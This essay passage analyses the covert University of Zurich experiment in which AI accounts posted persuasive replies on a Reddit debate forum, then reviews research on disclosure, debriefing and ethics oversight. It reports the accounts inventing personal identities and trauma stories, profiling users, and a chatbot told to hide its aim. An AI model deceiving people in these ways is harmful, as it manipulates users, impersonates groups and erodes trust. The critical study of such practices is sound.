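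The harm also went beyond the people who received replies. A statement quoted by the AI Incident Database lists among those harmed the groups the accounts impersonated and the forum itself, whose members can no longer be as sure that they are arguing with people.

### What the accounts wrote

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments that the moderators released. It found that 42.9% claimed an identity or personal experience, 46.1% referred to someone else's identity, and 67.2% did at least one of these. About 65% appealed to personal experience and 75% to outside sources such as laws or research.

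The 67.2% figure covers more than invented identities and personal profiling. In one published example, a comment counted as identity targeting because it mentioned teenagers. The 42.9% figure is a better guide to how often the accounts made up a personal background, though it could include minor claims, such as holding centrist political views.

A language model coded the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of its identity labels and found no systematic errors, but they tested its cognitive-bias labels more thoroughly. The dataset doesn't identify which comments were personalized, so it can't be used to tell whether invented identities were more common among those. They also didn't test whether comments with invented identities changed more minds.

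The paper concludes that the accounts appealed to authority far more often than people on the forum do. The human comments used for comparison came from earlier research, not from the same discussions, so differences in topic could explain part of the gap.

### Did the experiment need to be covert?

The researchers argued that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. They had a reasonable point about realism, but the design was poorly suited to answering their main question, which weakens the case for the deception.

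Their measure was the share of comments that earned a delta, the forum's award for changing someone's view.

| Author of the reply | Share earning a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The team replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only the 478 that nobody had later deleted. Munger, who runs online field experiments himself, argues in *do not worry about ethical implications* that this could explain the whole effect if persuasive exchanges were less likely to be deleted. The criticism is serious, but deletion probably doesn't explain all of it. If the three AI conditions were equal in size, about 70 of the 478 posts earned a delta. Even if none of the 583 discarded posts did, the rate would be 70 ÷ 1,061, or 6.6%, still more than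 twice the human rate.

A bigger problem with the comparison with humans is that researchers randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI reply, but not to AI or human replies. Unlike most users, the AI system wrote 16 drafts and chose the best, and unlike honest users, it could invent a personal history to fit the argument. The result therefore doesn't separate the AI's skill from the effects of the extra drafts and invented histories.

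In a randomized comparison, personalized and generic replies performed almost equally. With equal groups, the difference was 1 percentage point (interval roughly −7 to 10). Profiling was among the most intrusive parts of the study, and it produced no clear benefit.

The forum was also an unusual place to study covert influence because its users had invited persuasion, though not from an AI with an invented personal history. A delta can't show whether someone still held the new view a week later.

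Other designs could have answered parts of the question with less deception. OpenAI's test used only copies of the forum's posts, and Kalla's eight-week chatbot study tested covert arguments on people who had joined an experiment. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025), also from the University of Zurich, found that a bot could broaden discussions even when it identified itself as AI. None of these studies reproduces a stranger's hidden campaign on a public forum, but the need for realism doesn't justify false trauma stories. The researchers also could have asked the moderators for permission without telling every user.

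The moderators might have refused. A likely refusal is a reason to look for another community or design, because asking permission is meant to give people the chance to refuse.

### When honesty changes the result

Telling people that they are talking to AI has different effects from telling them that the AI is trying to persuade them. In a July 2026 experiment, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* randomly assigned 1,500 British adults to one of three disclosures before they discussed a policy with the same persuasive chatbot.

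| What people were told | Average change, scale points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| That they were talking to AI | 13.1 |
| The same, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made little difference, probably because 98% to 99% of people in every group realized that they had talked to a chatbot. The fuller disclosure reduced persuasion by about half. It gave the position the chatbot would argue for, its method and its instruction to hide its goal together, so the experiment can't show which detail mattered most. People who saw the fuller disclosure sent slightly more messages, so leaving early probably doesn't explain why they were persuaded less.

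An earlier study by Gallegos and colleagues tested labels on written messages, where the author is less obvious. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a policy, with a label saying it came from an AI, a label saying it came from a human expert, or no label. The messages moved people by an average of 9.7 scale points, and the labels had no significant effect on attitudes, although nearly everyone who saw one believed it.

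This weakens the Zurich researchers' claim that they had to hide the AI, but doesn't refute it. People on a forum might ignore a reply marked as AI, whereas participants in both labelling studies had already agreed to read or chat.

Even a general warning about persuasion can reduce its effect. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present one-sided information. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced attitude change by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%. Telling participants which side the chatbot would take did not clearly reduce it further.

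The reduction was only 1.8 scale points in the housing experiment and about 3.5 in the one on other political topics, because the chats were less persuasive to begin with. Trust in AI did not fall significantly, so the warning doesn't seem to have made people reject chatbots altogether.

A consent form that says "a chatbot will try to change your mind" warns participants about the persuasion attempt. If the warning halves a 12-point effect, researchers will measure 6 points, which is a good estimate for an openly persuasive campaign but too low for a covert one. Differences in consent forms could also explain some of the differences between experiments' results, so researchers should publish their exact wording.

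Authorized deception is a partial solution. Researchers tell people in advance that they will withhold or misstate something about the study's purpose, and only those who agree take part. American federal rules let some low-risk experiments with adults avoid full review if participants agree to the deception this way. The notice may still make people suspicious, but it doesn't have to mention persuasion. Researchers could also describe the planned deception to a separate sample of similar people and ask whether they would object.

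Researchers could measure how much consent changes the result by randomly giving half of the participants the general notice and the other half a full description of the chatbot's aim. The difference between the groups would show how far open experiments underestimate covert persuasion. Both groups would still know that they were in a study, so the experiment couldn't reproduce the conditions of ordinary Reddit use.

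### Does debriefing undo persuasion?

Telling people a researcher misled them doesn't always remove the false belief. In a 1975 experiment by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, people tried to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones and received random feedback on their performance. Even after learning the feedback was meaningless, those told they did well still rated themselves more highly than those told they did badly. Explaining how such beliefs can persist worked much better.

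More recently, *Debriefing works* (2023) reported encouraging results. Greene, Murphy and colleagues followed up 1,547 people a week after showing them invented news stories about COVID-19 and debriefing them in detail. False beliefs and memories had declined, but some of the decline could be ordinary forgetting, which comparing the same people over time can't rule out.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing debriefing after persuasion by a chatbot. GPT-4o increased people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had been unsure about, and a corrective conversation then reversed the increase. This suggests that a debriefing should address the chatbot's arguments, as a conversation can, and not just disclose its hidden aim.

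Correcting false claims in a debriefing is harder after a chatbot conversation than after a leaflet, because the chatbot may make different false claims to every participant. In the experiments reported in "The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI", nearly 90,000 claims failed an automated fact-check, too many for a standard debriefing page to cover. Researchers could have a model check each transcript and send the participant a list of corrections, with people reviewing a sample because the model also makes mistakes.

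If the chatbot's arguments were accurate, researchers may have nothing to correct. A participant who now supports a policy because of sound evidence does not need researchers to restore the old opinion. But if the chatbot presented only one side, researchers should tell participants so in the debriefing and provide the main opposing arguments.

The timing of the correction creates another conflict. Correcting participants immediately protects them but makes it impossible to measure how long the uncorrected effect would have lasted. Waiting several months allows researchers to measure this better but leaves participants with false beliefs that they might act on or repeat. A delay is easier to defend when the model used only accurate claims on a low-stakes topic.

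In the Zurich experiment, debriefing couldn't reach everyone. The researchers knew who had started each discussion, but many others may have read an invented story and left without posting anything.

### Who reviews companies and governments?

American universities must review research with human participants if the federal government funds it, though the rules exempt some low-risk studies. Most universities apply similar standards to their other research. For instance, Orchinik and Rand had approval from MIT's review committee and consent from all participants. British universities and funders also generally require review, but British law requires it mainly for medical research and a few other areas.

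| Who runs the persuasion study | Usual review | Does the law generally require a committee? |
|---|---|---|
| American university | Institutional review board | Yes, for federally funded research that isn't exempt |
| British university | University ethics committee | No, but university and funder rules usually do |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government guidance, plus a university committee in some joint studies | No |
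| Google DeepMind | The company's own ethics committee | No, if the company pays for the study itself |

The AI Security Institute is part of the British government, which advises social researchers to assess the ethics of their projects. The institute has run its main persuasion experiments with academics, so university committees can review that work. A study it ran alone wouldn't automatically have this outside check.

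Google DeepMind has a Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, which the company's papers have described as internal but staffed or chaired by outside academics. The committee is more independent than a product team reviewing its own experiment, but the company can decide what the committee reviews and how much outsiders learn about its decisions.

In the United States, privately funded company research generally falls outside the federal review rules unless it involves a drug, a medical device or another regulated product. Maryland law, however, applies the federal standards to research in the state regardless of who funds it. In other states, a company could therefore pay adults to chat with a persuasive model, or change its chatbot's answers for ordinary users, without a review board's approval. Privacy and consumer protection laws would still apply, and the EU's AI Act bans some harmful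 manipulation.

Working with a university doesn't always bring a company's experiment under ethics review. Facebook altered the news feeds of more than 689,000 users to see whether their emotions would change, and published the results with Cornell researchers in 2014. Cornell's review board decided it didn't need to review the project, because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had worked only with the results. An AI company could divide the work the same way in a persuasion experiment on its own users.
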